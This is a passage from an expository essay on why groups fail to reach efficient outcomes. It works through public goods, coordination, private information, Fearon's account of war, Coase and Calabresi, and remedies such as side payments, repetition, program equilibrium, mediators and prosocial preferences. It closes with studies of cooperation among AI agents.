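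Private and group interest conflict whenever the growth factor is above 1 but below the number of players. Adding players makes the conflict worse. With a growth factor of 1.6, a contributor gets back 0.4 of each unit in a group of four, but only 0.016 in a group of 100. Players can overcome this conflict without valuing others' gains as much as their own. In the group of four, the other three players receive a total of 1.2 from each unit contributed, so someone who values a unit in another player's hands at more than half a unit of their own will contribute, since 0.4 + ½ × 1.2 = 1. With 100 players, the threshold rises only to about 0.62.

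If the players can see who paid in, a contract that fines anyone who holds back would solve the problem. The problem is harder to solve when the contribution is effort that nobody else can observe. *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson 2007) gives the example of a project that costs 100 and returns 240 if it succeeds. A diligent manager succeeds half the time, so the project is worth 120 on average, or 20 more than it costs. A manager who abuses the position succeeds only a quarter of the time but gets private benefits worth 30.

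Investors can pay the manager for success, but they can't pay for diligence directly. Diligence raises the chance of success by 25 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least 120 to outweigh the 30 the manager could gain from abuse. The manager would then earn 60 on average, and the investors would get back only 60 of their 100. They won't fund the project, even though the manager's gain would exceed their loss by 20. A manager with savings of 40 could agree to forfeit them if the project failed, which would let the investors break even. A manager with no savings can't make that offer, so the project goes unfunded and the surplus of 20 is lost.

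### Shared goals and several equilibria

Agents can also fall short when they all want the same thing. Sourbut and colleagues illustrate this with two bands of hunter-gatherers who share their food. If both bands gather fruit, each scores 2. If one band hunts a mammoth alone, it catches nothing, and each scores 1 because only the other band brings back fruit. If both hunt, they have a good chance of catching a mammoth, and each scores 10.

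It is a Nash equilibrium for both bands to hunt, but also for both to gather, because a band that expects the other to gather would lower the score from 2 to 1 by hunting. The bands can stay with fruit simply because each expects the other to, even if neither is selfish or mistaken about the value of a mammoth. The price of anarchy is 10 ÷ 2 = 5, compared with 3 in the stag hunt.

How likely the bands are to get stuck depends on how confident each must be that the other will hunt. If a band thinks the other will hunt with probability *q*, hunting scores 1 + 9*q* on average and gathering scores 2 − *q*. Hunting is better whenever *q* is above 0.1, so each band only needs to be more than 10% confident that the other will hunt. Two bands with no history could probably reach that level of confidence, but two bands that have gathered every morning for years might not.

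Larger groups need more confidence in each member. Suppose the hunt requires ten bands, and a band that goes hunting gets 10 if all the others come and 1 if any stays away, while gathering always yields 2. Hunting is the better choice only if the chance that all nine others come is above 1 in 9. If the bands decide independently, each has to be at least 78% likely to come.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) calls failures among agents with the same goal "miscoordination" and failures among agents with different goals "conflict". Many situations fall in between. Suppose two friends want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Stravinsky and the other Bach. Going together is worth 3 to the friend who gets their favourite and 2 to the other, and going alone is worth nothing to either. Going together to either concert is an equilibrium on the frontier.

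If the friends can't talk, there is also an equilibrium in which each goes to their own favourite concert three times in five and to the other concert the rest of the time. They then meet only 48% of the time, and each gets an average payoff of 1.2. Each would do better by always going to the other's favourite, provided the other knew this and went there too.

### Private information

Everyone in the mammoth hunt knows what each outcome is worth to everyone else, but a buyer and a seller often know only what an object is worth to themselves. In one of Myerson's examples, a seller values an object at either $0 or $80, and a buyer values it at either $20 or $100. Each thinks the other's two values are equally likely. Both could gain from a sale unless the seller's value is $80 and the buyer's is $20.

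A mediator might ask both for their values and, whenever the buyer's stated value is higher, set a price halfway between the two. Suppose the buyer is honest and the seller's true value is 0. If the seller admits this, he gets 10 half the time and 50 the other half, for an average of 30. If he claims a value of 80, he can't sell to the low-value buyer but gets 90 from the high-value buyer, for an average of 45. So he has reason to lie, and the high-value buyer has the mirror-image reason to claim a value of 20. In one equilibrium, each of them lies 60% of the time. Both then lie in 36% of cases, and a seller with no use for the object fails to sell it to a buyer who values it at 100.

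A better mediator would make lying less attractive. In Myerson's solution, the sale goes through only five times in six when one trader reports a value that leaves little room for a deal. A trader who exaggerates then risks losing the sale, so honesty becomes an equilibrium. But one time in twelve, the traders miss a sale that would have benefited both. Myerson shows that no other voluntary procedure could make this happen less often.

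In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that no procedure can ensure that one seller and one possible buyer trade an indivisible object exactly when the buyer values it more, if the following conditions hold. The traders' values are independent, each can fall anywhere within some range, and the two ranges overlap. Each trader knows their own value but only the probabilities of the other's possible values. Both want to maximise their expected gain, either can refuse to take part if they expect to lose, and no outsider adds money.

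To see why, suppose each trader's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. We only need to consider procedures in which honesty is an equilibrium. For any other procedure, a mediator could ask for the traders' true values and then carry out the strategies they would have used, with the same result. Economists call this the revelation principle.

If trade always took place when it should, a seller with value *v* would sell whenever the buyer's value was higher, which has probability 1 − *v*. He could also pretend that his value was slightly higher, say *v* + *ε*. He would then sell as often, and for as much money, as a seller who really had that value, but would be parting with something worth *ε* less to him. To keep him honest, the procedure has to leave him better off than that other seller by about *ε* times the chance of a sale. Adding up these steps from 1 down to *v*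 gives an expected profit of at least

(1 − *v*)² ÷ 2,

which averages 1/6 over all sellers. By the same argument, the buyer also needs 1/6 on average. But the trades themselves create only 1/6, so an outsider would have to supply the other 1/6.

Without a subsidy, the best the traders can do is trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. If *d* is the amount by which the buyer's value exceeds the seller's, its density is 1 − *d*, so their expected gain is the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 1/4 to 1, which equals 9/64. That is about 84% of the 1/6 they could get if each knew the other's value. They miss the 44% of worthwhile trades that have the smallest gains.

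A simple game achieves this. The buyer and seller each write down a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. Myerson and Satterthwaite credit the analysis of this game to Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson. In equilibrium, a seller with value *v* asks for ⅔*v* + ¼, and a buyer with value *w* offers ⅔*w* + 1/12. If the object is worth 0.4 to the seller and 0.6 to the buyer, the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48, so they don't trade and lose a possible gain of 0.2.

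Trade can be efficient when the theorem's conditions don't hold. If the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 leads to every worthwhile trade and no others. It can also matter who owns the object at the start. In Myerson's example, if the owner's value is 20 or 100 and the potential buyer's is 0 or 80, a price of 50 always leaves the object with whoever values it more. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, Figueroa and Skreta (2026) study when efficient trade is possible with two assets instead of one. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) notes that double auctions, in which buyers and sellers post prices, can be efficient even when each trader has private information.

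The traders could also avoid the problem by agreeing on a procedure before they learn their values. Economists had already found procedures that lead to every worthwhile trade without a subsidy, but under these procedures some traders who know their own values expect to lose. A trader who doesn't yet know their value could expect to gain, and would agree to take part. But a trader who then learns that they should expect to lose will want to withdraw, so the agreement works only if the traders can bind themselves. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules* (Crawford, 1985) examines how the timing of commitment affects what contracts can achieve.

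### Promises that agents cannot keep

States often cannot bind themselves in this way, because no court can enforce their agreements. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states go to war when war is costly to both sides. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100. The stronger has a 60% chance of winning all of it in a war that would cost each side 10. War is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to the stronger state and 40 − 10 = 30 to the weaker. Both states do better than war under any peaceful division that gives the stronger one more than 50 and less than 70. The range is 20 wide because war would destroy 20, just as the range of possible deals with the monopolist was as wide as the deadweight loss.

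On this basis, Fearon rejects several familiar explanations of war. The absence of a world government doesn't explain why states fight, because it also leaves them free to negotiate. Nor does an expected net gain from fighting, because the stronger state here expects to gain 50 from a war but would still prefer 60 without one. Fearon sets aside irrational leaders and leaders who leave others to suffer the losses of war, although he considers the latter very important in practice. He wants to know what could stop rational states from finding a deal.

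One obstacle is private information. Suppose the stronger state makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand without knowing how much war would cost the weaker one. There is a three-in-four chance that the cost is 30, in which case the weaker state would concede up to 90, and a one-in-four chance that it is only 10, in which case the weaker state would fight rather than concede more than 70. The weaker state would accept a demand for 70 in either case. If the stronger state demands 90, it gets 90 if the weaker state accepts and 50 if they fight, for an average of ¾ × 90 + ¼ × 50 = 80. The stronger state therefore demands 90 and accepts a 25% risk of war.

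The weaker state could say that war would cost it only 10. But it would say the same if the cost were 30, because if the other side believed the claim, the weaker state would get 30 instead of 10. Fearon stresses this incentive to mislead because ignorance alone would not explain a war that the two sides could avoid by talking.

States may also be unable to agree because power is shifting. Suppose the territory yields 100 a year for four years, and a war now would decide who gets it for all four. The stronger state has a 60% chance of winning today but will have only a 20% chance next year, because its rival is arming. Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 400 − 10 = 230 to the declining state and 0.4 × 400 − 10 = 150 to the rising one. Both would prefer a peaceful split of 240 and 160.

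The declining state can receive at most 100 in the first year, so this split requires the rising state to hand over another 140 later. By then, the rising state could get 0.8 × 300 − 10 = 230 of the remaining 300 by fighting, so it would not settle for the 160 that this split leaves it. The declining state can count on no more than 100 now and 70 later, so it attacks. The rising state would promise more today, but the declining state would not believe it. This is why Fearon attributes preventive war to a commitment problem and not to the growth of a rival's power as such.

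An advantage to striking first has a similar effect. In the example of the single territory worth 100, suppose the stronger state wins 75% of the time if it attacks first, and the weaker wins 55% of the time if it attacks first. A surprise attack is then worth 65 to the stronger state and 45 to the weaker. These add up to 110, so no division of 100 would deter both.

Finally, the stakes may be hard to divide. Only one prince can sit on a throne, and a state that gives up the throne gets 0, which is worse than the 50 or 30 it expects from war. Fearon finds this explanation less convincing, because states can pay each other, link the dispute to other issues, or take turns. They could even draw lots. A draw with the same 60:40 odds as the war would be worth 60 and 40, so both states would do better than by fighting. But the loser would get nothing and could still expect 50 or 30 from a war,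 so the states would again face the problem that they cannot commit to accepting the result.

### What writers on AI conflict add

These causes of war don't depend on the parties being human. Hammond and colleagues list information asymmetries and commitment problems among the factors that could make groups of AI agents fail. They also argue that agents faithfully serving different people can still come into conflict if those people's interests diverge.

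Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that even very intelligent systems might fail to find a deal, because intelligence doesn't determine which of several reasonable rules a bargainer uses. In the territorial dispute, the stronger system might think it fair to divide the land in proportion to strength, 60 to 40, while the weaker favours equal halves. Both divisions are at least as good as war for each side. But if each side has committed to rejecting anything less than its own rule gives it, the stronger insists on 60 and the weaker on 50, and they fight even though neither is hiding anything.

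Such a commitment may be reasonable, because an agent that accepts any offer better than war invites others to exploit it. Torges suggests that AI systems could learn to refuse unfair offers through competitive training or by imitating people, or that their developers could build in this behavior. Agents might hurry to commit first so that others have to adapt to them.

Bargainers may also start from different beliefs. One system may make a serious threat that the other takes for a bluff, and both may be reasonable given how they were trained. If one side in the territorial dispute believes it has a 75% chance of winning and the other believes it has a 50% chance, they expect 65 and 40 from war, and no division gives both sides at least what they expect from war.

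The systems also cannot simply settle these differences by agreeing on a common rule or set of beliefs, because any choice favours one side and they would have to bargain over that too. Torges considers this problem more likely if developers build their systems separately. As a human analogy, Torges cites research by Joseph Henrich and colleagues on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. Average offers by Western students usually ranged from 42% to 48%, while those in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. Torges treats studies in which people from different cultures play each other as only weak evidence that such differences cause losses, because players may also distrust strangers.

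Better knowledge of the frontier might make agreement harder. Torges quotes Oran Young's observation that negotiators who already know the frontier concentrate on getting their favourite point on it, which can lead to stalemate. Negotiators who don't know it have more reason to explore. They may settle for a deal that misses some joint gains, but a stalemate could lose the group much more.

Torges's argument shows that capable agents can fail to reach the frontier, but not that they usually would. Two systems might reason their way to a rule that both find acceptable. Torges allows for this, and replies only that training is not guaranteed to produce systems inclined to reason this way.

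Another essay, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's account to states rather than to AI systems. It argues that private information and especially commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops artificial superintelligence. The reasoning resembles the four-year example, but with a much larger shift in power. It is strongest if the state that is behind expects the shift to be large and permanent, because no concession made now could then make up for what that state stands to lose.

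### Whether anything is ever inefficient

Economists describe many of these obstacles as transaction costs, the costs of finding, negotiating and enforcing deals. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that without such costs, people would trade their way to an efficient outcome whoever owned what at the start. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi extends this argument in *The Pointlessness of Pareto* (1991) to conclude that society is always on the Pareto frontier.

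Calabresi's reason is that transaction costs are as real as any other cost. An engine that lost less energy to friction could make everyone better off, but we don't call a society inefficient for not having invented that engine yet. He sees no difference between lacking a better engine and lacking a cheap way to enforce agreements. Both limit what a society can currently do, so both help define its frontier.

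Calabresi also asks why a group wouldn't already have made an available change that would hurt nobody. Someone may expect to lose, in which case the change is not a Pareto improvement. He counts people who object out of envy or moral disapproval among the losers. Or the group may lack the knowledge or organisation to make the change, in which case it is not yet available. The robbers in the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, have no organisation to enforce silence, and creating one would be too expensive or would harm the jailer.

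Calabresi thinks the Pareto test is no use for judging existing arrangements, so he does not infer that they are good. He thinks people should argue openly about who ought to gain and who ought to lose. He also accepts that it can be worth paying people to look for better arrangements, as it can be with inventors.

Removing an obstacle has a cost. The four players with the common pot lose 24 by contributing nothing. If they could pay someone 5 to enforce contributions, they would be 19 better off. If the enforcer charged 30, they would do better to leave things as they are, and calling the whole 24 avoidable waste would be misleading.

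The claim that groups immediately make every improvement open to them is harder to accept. Two bands that have always gathered fruit may both know that hunting mammoth together would be better. Nobody would lose from it, and a single conversation might be enough to arrange it. Calabresi could call the missing conversation a transaction cost, since he counts even a delay in reaching agreement as one. But then his claim would be true however people behaved, and it would not distinguish bands that need a conversation from bands that have no mammoth to hunt.

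When people have private information, economists can separate more precisely what a group could change from what it could not. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, compare six concepts of efficiency. Three of them take into account that people reveal what they know only if they have reason to, and the other three ignore this. Each set has one concept that evaluates people's welfare before anyone has private information, one that does so when each person knows only their own, and one that does so when everyone knows everything.

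Efficiency in the classical sense compares an outcome with what a planner who knew everyone's values could achieve. Incentive efficiency compares one rule for reaching outcomes with other rules that self-interested people would actually follow. Applied to the buyer and seller whose values lie between 0 and 1, the two standards give different verdicts:

| Arrangement | When they trade | Expected gain | Share of the maximum |
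|---|---|---|---|
| **Planner who knows both values** | Buyer's value is higher | 1/6 | 100% |
| **Best voluntary procedure** | Buyer's value is higher by at least 1/4 | 9/64 | 84% |
| **Fixed price of ½** | Seller's value is below ½ and buyer's is above | 1/8 | 75% |
| **Broker who maximises profit** | Buyer's value is higher by at least ½ | 1/12 | 50% |

The gap between the first two rows is the loss that private information causes even under the best rule. It is reasonable to call this loss a constraint, as Calabresi does with every obstacle. But the fixed price also falls below the second row, and private information does not make that further loss unavoidable.

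Replacing the fixed price with the best procedure would also pass a strict Pareto test, even after the traders know their own values. A seller with value *v* below ½ expects (½ − *v*) ÷ 2 from the fixed price. He expects (¾ − *v*)² ÷ 2 from the best procedure, which is larger by (*v* − ¼)² ÷ 2, an amount that is never negative. Sellers with values between ½ and ¾ also gain, because the fixed price gives them nothing, and those above ¾ get nothing either way. The same holds for buyers by symmetry. The traders can therefore be inefficient even if we take their private information as given.

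Calabresi's question about who loses matters more in the broker's case. Replacing the broker's rule with the best procedure would raise the total gain from 1/12 to 9/64, but the broker would lose an expected profit of 1/24. If the broker counts as a member of the group, the change is a Pareto improvement only if the broker is compensated.

Whether a rule is efficient also depends on when we evaluate welfare. In Myerson's example with four possible pairs of values, the rule that misses the fewest sales gives each trader an expected profit of 16.67 before they know their values, but it gives nothing to a seller whose value is 80. A second rule lets the sale go through only half the time when one trader reports a value that leaves little room for a deal. It lowers the average profit to 15, but a seller who knows his value is 80 expects 5 under it, so he will object to giving it up. Once the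 traders know their values, both rules are incentive efficient, although both traders would have preferred the first rule before they knew them.

Incentive efficiency doesn't guarantee that a rule will last. Holmstrom and Myerson give an example in which everyone may reject an incentive-efficient rule.

We can treat other obstacles the same way, by comparing what a group achieves with the best it could achieve while the obstacle remains and the best it could achieve without it. In the four-year territorial dispute, war destroys 20. If the states cannot enforce promises, neither can avoid that loss by offering a better deal. They are 20 short of the frontier they could reach with enforceable treaties, so any means of binding the rising state that used up less than 20 would leave them better off in total.

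## What moves a group closer to the frontier

Neither of the two cars on the congested autobahn will switch to the beachfront road alone, because switching would cut its payoff from 3 to 2. Anything that moves the cars to the frontier has to change how switching compares with staying.

### Side payments

The simplest remedy is for the car on the autobahn to pay the car on the beachfront. Without a payment, the car on the beachfront is 1 worse off than before, and the car with the autobahn to itself is 3 better off. Any payment between 1 and 3 leaves both better off, and a payment of 2 gives them 4 each.

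If the payment is a binding promise, it also makes the outcome stable. Suppose the first car promises to pay 2 whenever it takes the autobahn and the second takes the beachfront. The second car then gets 4 from the beachfront and 3 from the autobahn, so it takes the beachfront. The first car prefers the autobahn whatever the second does, so the only equilibrium is now on the frontier.

This works only if the cars have something to pay with that both value. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026), a comparison of ways to get AI agents to cooperate, points out that this is often not the case. For example, someone who is emotionally attached to an object can't pass on its full value by giving it away. Where payments are possible, they can also enlarge the feasible set. In one of the paper's examples, a player can take 1 for herself, or take nothing and let another player have 10. If the other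 player promises her 5 for choosing the second option, both end up with 5, although no outcome of the original game gave her more than 1.

In 1960, Ronald Coase applied this reasoning to harm that one party does to another. Suppose a factory's smoke costs a neighbour 50 a year, and a filter would cost 30. If the neighbour has a right to clean air, the factory installs the filter because that is cheaper than compensating him. If the factory has a right to emit smoke, the neighbour pays it between 30 and 50 to install the filter. The filter is installed either way, and the law determines only who pays. If the filter cost 80, the smoke would continue under either rule, but a neighbour with a right to clean air would receive between 50 and 80 for putting up with it.

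The initial assignment of rights matters more when people differ in wealth. A neighbour who has only 20 can't buy a filter that is worth 50 to him. Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* gives the example of a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because he needs the cash. Krier adds that people tend to demand more for giving up a right than they would pay to acquire it.

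Even free and binding promises may not lead to an efficient outcome. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2005 result by Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that payments each player can promise unilaterally will not achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

Such promises can fail, as in the following game. Two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, she gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose each promises to pay the other 2.01 for cooperating. Both then cooperate, the payments cancel out, and each gets 3.

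But one player can gain by changing her promise. She commits to giving back whatever she receives for cooperating, and to paying the other player 1.01 if he cooperates while she defects. Now she does better by defecting, whatever he does. Since she will defect, he gets 1.01 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so he cooperates. She gets 3.99 instead of 3, while their combined payoff falls from 6 to 5.

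If a contract takes effect only when both players have accepted it, neither can change one side of the deal alone. Tewolde and colleagues note that later research has focused on contracts of this type and on payments made in small steps. Payments still don't remove the loss caused by private information, which Myerson and Satterthwaite identified.

### Repetition

Cars that can't pay each other could take turns. Suppose they alternate on the autobahn, and if either ever takes it out of turn, both take it on every later journey. Let *δ* be the weight a car gives to its next journey relative to the present one. It is below 1 if the car is impatient or if there may not be a next journey. A car that is due to take the beachfront expects

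2 + 6*δ* + 2*δ*² + 6*δ*³ + … = (2 + 6*δ*) ÷ (1 − *δ*²)

from keeping to the arrangement. If it takes the autobahn instead, it gets 3 now and 3 on every later journey, which is worth

3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − *δ*).

Multiplying both values by 1 − *δ*² shows that the car will yield if 2 + 6*δ* ≥ 3 + 3*δ*, which means *δ* ≥ 1/3. By yielding, it gets 1 less now and 3 more on the next journey. The car whose turn it is to take the autobahn has no reason to deviate, and the threat is credible because the congested outcome is a Nash equilibrium.

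At *δ* = 1/3, the car that yields first is no better off than under permanent congestion, so the other car gets the whole gain. As *δ* approaches 1, it matters less who goes first, and both average close to 4 per journey. Shorter turns also make cooperation easier. If the cars swap roads every *k* journeys, the condition becomes *δ*ᵏ ≥ 1/3, so cars that swap every thirty journeys need a *δ* of about 0.96 or higher.

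The threat of permanent congestion is harsher than necessary. Suppose a car that takes the autobahn out of turn has to share it on the next journey, after which the cars resume their original schedule. It still gains 1 now and loses 3 on the next journey, so the threshold is still 1/3. This shorter punishment is better if drivers sometimes make mistakes, because one mistake no longer ends cooperation permanently.

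Repetition can also sustain contributions to the common pot if the four players threaten to stop contributing once any of them holds back. A player who holds back gets 22 instead of 16 in that round, but 10 instead of 16 in every later round, so the threat is enough if *δ* is at least 1/2.

The players must be able to see what the others did, and they must not know which round is the last. If they knew, nobody would cooperate in that round, since there would be no later cooperation to lose. They would then have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first round.

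Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) add in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that some games, such as a nuclear war, happen only once. Repeated games also have a vast range of equilibria. According to results called folk theorems, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them. These include good and wasteful outcomes, and the theorems don't indicate which the players will reach.

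Cooperation may also collapse suddenly. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a model by Moon and Conitzer in which players on a social network hear from their neighbours about defections. As conditions gradually worsened, the largest group that could sustain cooperation dropped abruptly from everyone to no one.

### Conditional commitment

Agents who meet only once can still cooperate if each can make its action depend on the other's. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of two charitable funds with $10,000 each. Both value a dollar spent on climate change at 2, and each values a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If both clean their streets, each gets 30,000. If both give to the climate, each gets 40,000, because it also benefits from the other's donation. But a fund that cleans its streets while the other gives to the climate gets 50,000. Neither will donate to the climate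 unconditionally, although both would sign a pledge that binds them only if the other signs too.

Computer programs can make such pledges without a court. In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a pair of programs where neither player would gain by submitting a different one. Conitzer and Oesterheld also credit Ariel Rubinstein and several earlier writers for the idea.

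The owners of the two cars could both submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, follow the coin. Otherwise take the autobahn." Both cars then follow the coin and average 4. An owner who submits anything else faces a car on the autobahn and gets at most 3, so neither owner has reason to change. The car that loses the toss takes the beachfront because its owner can no longer change the decision. This solves the commitment problem if each owner can verify that the car will run the program they read.

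The same method supports many other outcomes. The coin could give the first car the autobahn with any probability between 1/4 and 3/4, since both cars would still average at least 3. The programs could also follow a fair coin on only one journey in ten and congest the autobahn on the rest. Each car would then average 3.1, and an owner who submitted a different program would get no more than 3. Program equilibrium therefore doesn't guarantee an efficient outcome. If the owners write programs with different coins, the programs don't match and both cars take the autobahn.

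Requiring an exact match is also fragile, because one extra space in the code would prevent cooperation. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe more robust programs, some of which cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate with them. A simpler one, by Oesterheld, cooperates unconditionally 1% of the time and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result.

When two copies of this program play each other, each simulation has a 1% chance of ending in immediate cooperation. The chain of simulations therefore ends after about 100 steps on average, and each program above the last one copies its cooperation. If an opponent always defects, the program defects against it 99% of the time. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 4 for a lone defector, that opponent averages 1.03.

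Agents who can't read each other's code may be able to give up options step by step. Conitzer and Oesterheld compare this with nuclear disarmament, in which each side destroys some warheads only after verifying that the other has done so. The steps must be ordered so that neither side ever gains by stopping partway. Such a sequence does not always exist, and determining whether one does is computationally hard.

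### Shared signals and mediators

Agents can also coordinate by acting on a signal that all of them see. In a correlated equilibrium, a signal recommends an action to each agent, and no agent gains by disobeying if it expects the others to obey. The two friends who prefer different concerts can toss a coin to decide which one to attend. Each then averages 2.5, compared with 1.2 if they choose independently at the equilibrium odds. The friend who loses the toss still gets 2 from following it and would get nothing from going to the other concert alone.

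The coin alone doesn't work for the two cars, because the loser prefers a congested autobahn to the beachfront. If congestion on the autobahn lowered each car's payoff by 5 instead of 3, sharing it would be worth only 1, and the loser would take the beachfront voluntarily. A shared signal therefore solves coordination problems, but it can't make an agent choose an action that is worse for it whatever the others do. Likewise, non-binding talk could help the two bands agree to hunt a mammoth, but it would not stop the robbers from confessing. Tewolde and colleagues exclude both from their comparison for this reason.

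A mediator goes further by acting for the agents that delegate to it. Suppose a navigation service announces that if both cars delegate, it will toss a fair coin and send one to each road, and if only one does, it will send that car to the autobahn. If the other car delegates, a car gets 4 on average by delegating and at most 3 by choosing its own road. If the other car doesn't delegate, the service makes the choice the car would have made anyway. So delegating is never worse than choosing either road, and is sometimes better.

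The drivers have to trust the service to follow its rule, and they must be unable to take back control after losing the toss. The rule also has to be a good one, since delegating would be risky if the service sent a car to the beachfront when only its driver had delegated. Delegation can still fail under a good rule, because if neither driver delegates, neither gains by being the first.

### Caring about others

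All of these arrangements work for agents that care only about their own payoffs. Another approach is to change what they care about. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, study agents that maximise

own payoff + *λ* × total payoff of the group,

where *λ* = 0 means that the agent is selfish. In the game with the common pot, everyone contributes if *λ* is above 1, which is the same as valuing a unit in another player's hands at more than half a unit of one's own.

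Huang and colleagues prove that every agent is better off when all of them act for the group than when all act selfishly, if three conditions hold. First, each agent gains privately by defecting, whatever the others do, so selfish agents all defect. Second, each switch from defection to cooperation raises the group's total payoff, whatever the others do, so agents acting for the group all cooperate. Third, each agent prefers everyone cooperating to everyone defecting.

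Agents stay at the outcome with the highest total only if they care enough about the group and know which outcome that is. Huang and colleagues show that some finite *λ* is always large enough if any agent that deviated alone would reduce the total. They assume that all agents have the same *λ*, so the result doesn't mean that an agent gains by being the only one who cares. In the common-pot game, a lone contributor gets 4 instead of 10, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single defector can make cooperation collapse.

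The two-car game doesn't meet the conditions. Moving to the beachfront raises the total from 6 to 8 if the other car is on the autobahn, but lowers it from 8 to 0 if the other car is already on the beachfront. If *λ* is above 1/2, a car will yield to one that takes the autobahn, and the pair reaches the frontier. But the car that yields gets 2, less than it would get if both were selfish. Huang and colleagues cite a 2010 finding by Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues that altruism can do harm in some congestion games, and reply that such games are not social dilemmas because the best action depends on what others do.

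One argument for prosocial agents rests on the limits of contracts. Selfish agents provably fall short of the best total payoff if situations can arise in which no contract makes the best outcome an equilibrium. This follows almost directly from assuming that such situations can arise, so the important question is when they do. They arise when an agent can defect without leaving evidence, since a contract can't penalise what nobody can verify, or when the gain from defecting exceeds the largest possible fine.

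Huang and colleagues had five language models play prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts in which each player also chose a hidden level of effort. Even with an enforced contract, models told to be selfish reached the best total in only 39% of the prisoner's dilemmas and 32% of the stag hunts. They usually took the cooperative action but put in little effort. Models told to maximise the group's total almost always reached the best outcome, even without a contract. That result is weak evidence that prosociality is a general remedy, because the models only had to follow their instructions to succeed.

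Some contracts failed because the agents chose poor terms and rarely revised them. In a fishing simulation, the agents could have written the best possible rule, but they set catch limits well below what the pond could sustain. They renegotiated in only 12% of the rounds in which the contract was provably wasteful.

### Comparing the mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues tested several of these devices on the same AI agents. They used four games in which selfish play leads to a worse outcome for everyone:

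- In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 2 each and mutual defection pays 1 each. A lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers choose prices from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower price, but the cheaper seller gets 2 more and the dearer one 2 less. Each wants to undercut the other, which drives both down to 2.
- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns. Investing and sharing gives each 10, while refusing to do either gives each 4.
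- The public goods game is the game with the common pot, with three players and a growth factor of 1.5.

The agents were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues told each one to maximise its own points. They ran nearly every combination of agents three times, for more than 50,000 decisions in total.

In the repetition setup, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and saw the last three rounds. In the reputation setup, players changed partners each round and saw their new partner's record. One version also showed the records of that partner's earlier partners. In theory the extra records help, because a player who defects to punish a cheat looks like a cheat to anyone who sees only her own actions.

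For mediation, each agent proposed a mediator, and for contracts, each proposed a set of payments. The agents voted on the proposals, and each then chose whether to delegate to the winning mediator or accept the winning contract.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that mediation and contracts can support cooperation in these games, and that repetition and reputation with the longer records can too if further rounds are likely enough. But the agents did much better with some of these mechanisms than with others. The table shows their average payoffs over the four games, on a scale where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

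| Mechanism | All agents equally common | After selection for high payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 7% | 2% |
| **Repetition** | 59% | 99% |
| **Reputation, partner's record only** | 32% | – |
| **Reputation, with earlier partners' records** | 23% | – |
| **Mediation** | 70% | 100% |
| **Contracts** | 80% | nearly 100% |

Without a mechanism, nearly all the agents defected almost every time. The exception was GPT-4o, the oldest model, which cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The ranking of the mechanisms is only approximate, because the figure for repetition has a margin of error of ±14 percentage points.

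Reputation did worst, and more information about past partners appeared to make it worse. Agents cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. Showing agents fewer past rounds improved the results, so they may have had trouble using long histories. Mediation was less effective because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate, even when delegating was in their interest.

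Contracts worked well partly because a single good proposal was enough for the whole group. In all but two combinations of mechanism and game, at least one proposal won unanimous approval between 70% and 90% of the time. But the gains were uneven. Gemini without reasoning averaged 114% of the cooperative payoff under contracts, while Claude averaged 56%. An agent can exceed 100% because contracts allow payments on top of the game's payoffs.

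The last column comes from a simulation in which agents with higher payoffs gradually became more common. This raised cooperation under repetition, mediation and contracts, mostly by removing agents that used these mechanisms badly. That is encouraging for a market in which users switch to better agents, but the simulation included only six fixed agents, so we can't tell from it whether a newly trained agent would find a way to exploit the others. Tewolde and colleagues also warn that these mechanisms can support collusion against people outside the group.

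### Whether AI will make bargaining cheap

Transaction costs prevent many deals that would benefit everyone involved. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote his essay in a personal capacity, argues that AI agents could remove most of these costs. In one of his examples, the agent of a parent whose child has asthma quotes diesel lorries a high price to enter the street. A lorry's agent compares the price with the cost of a detour and either pays or reroutes the lorry. If a neighbour is in labour, everyone's agents drop the price so that she can reach the hospital quickly.

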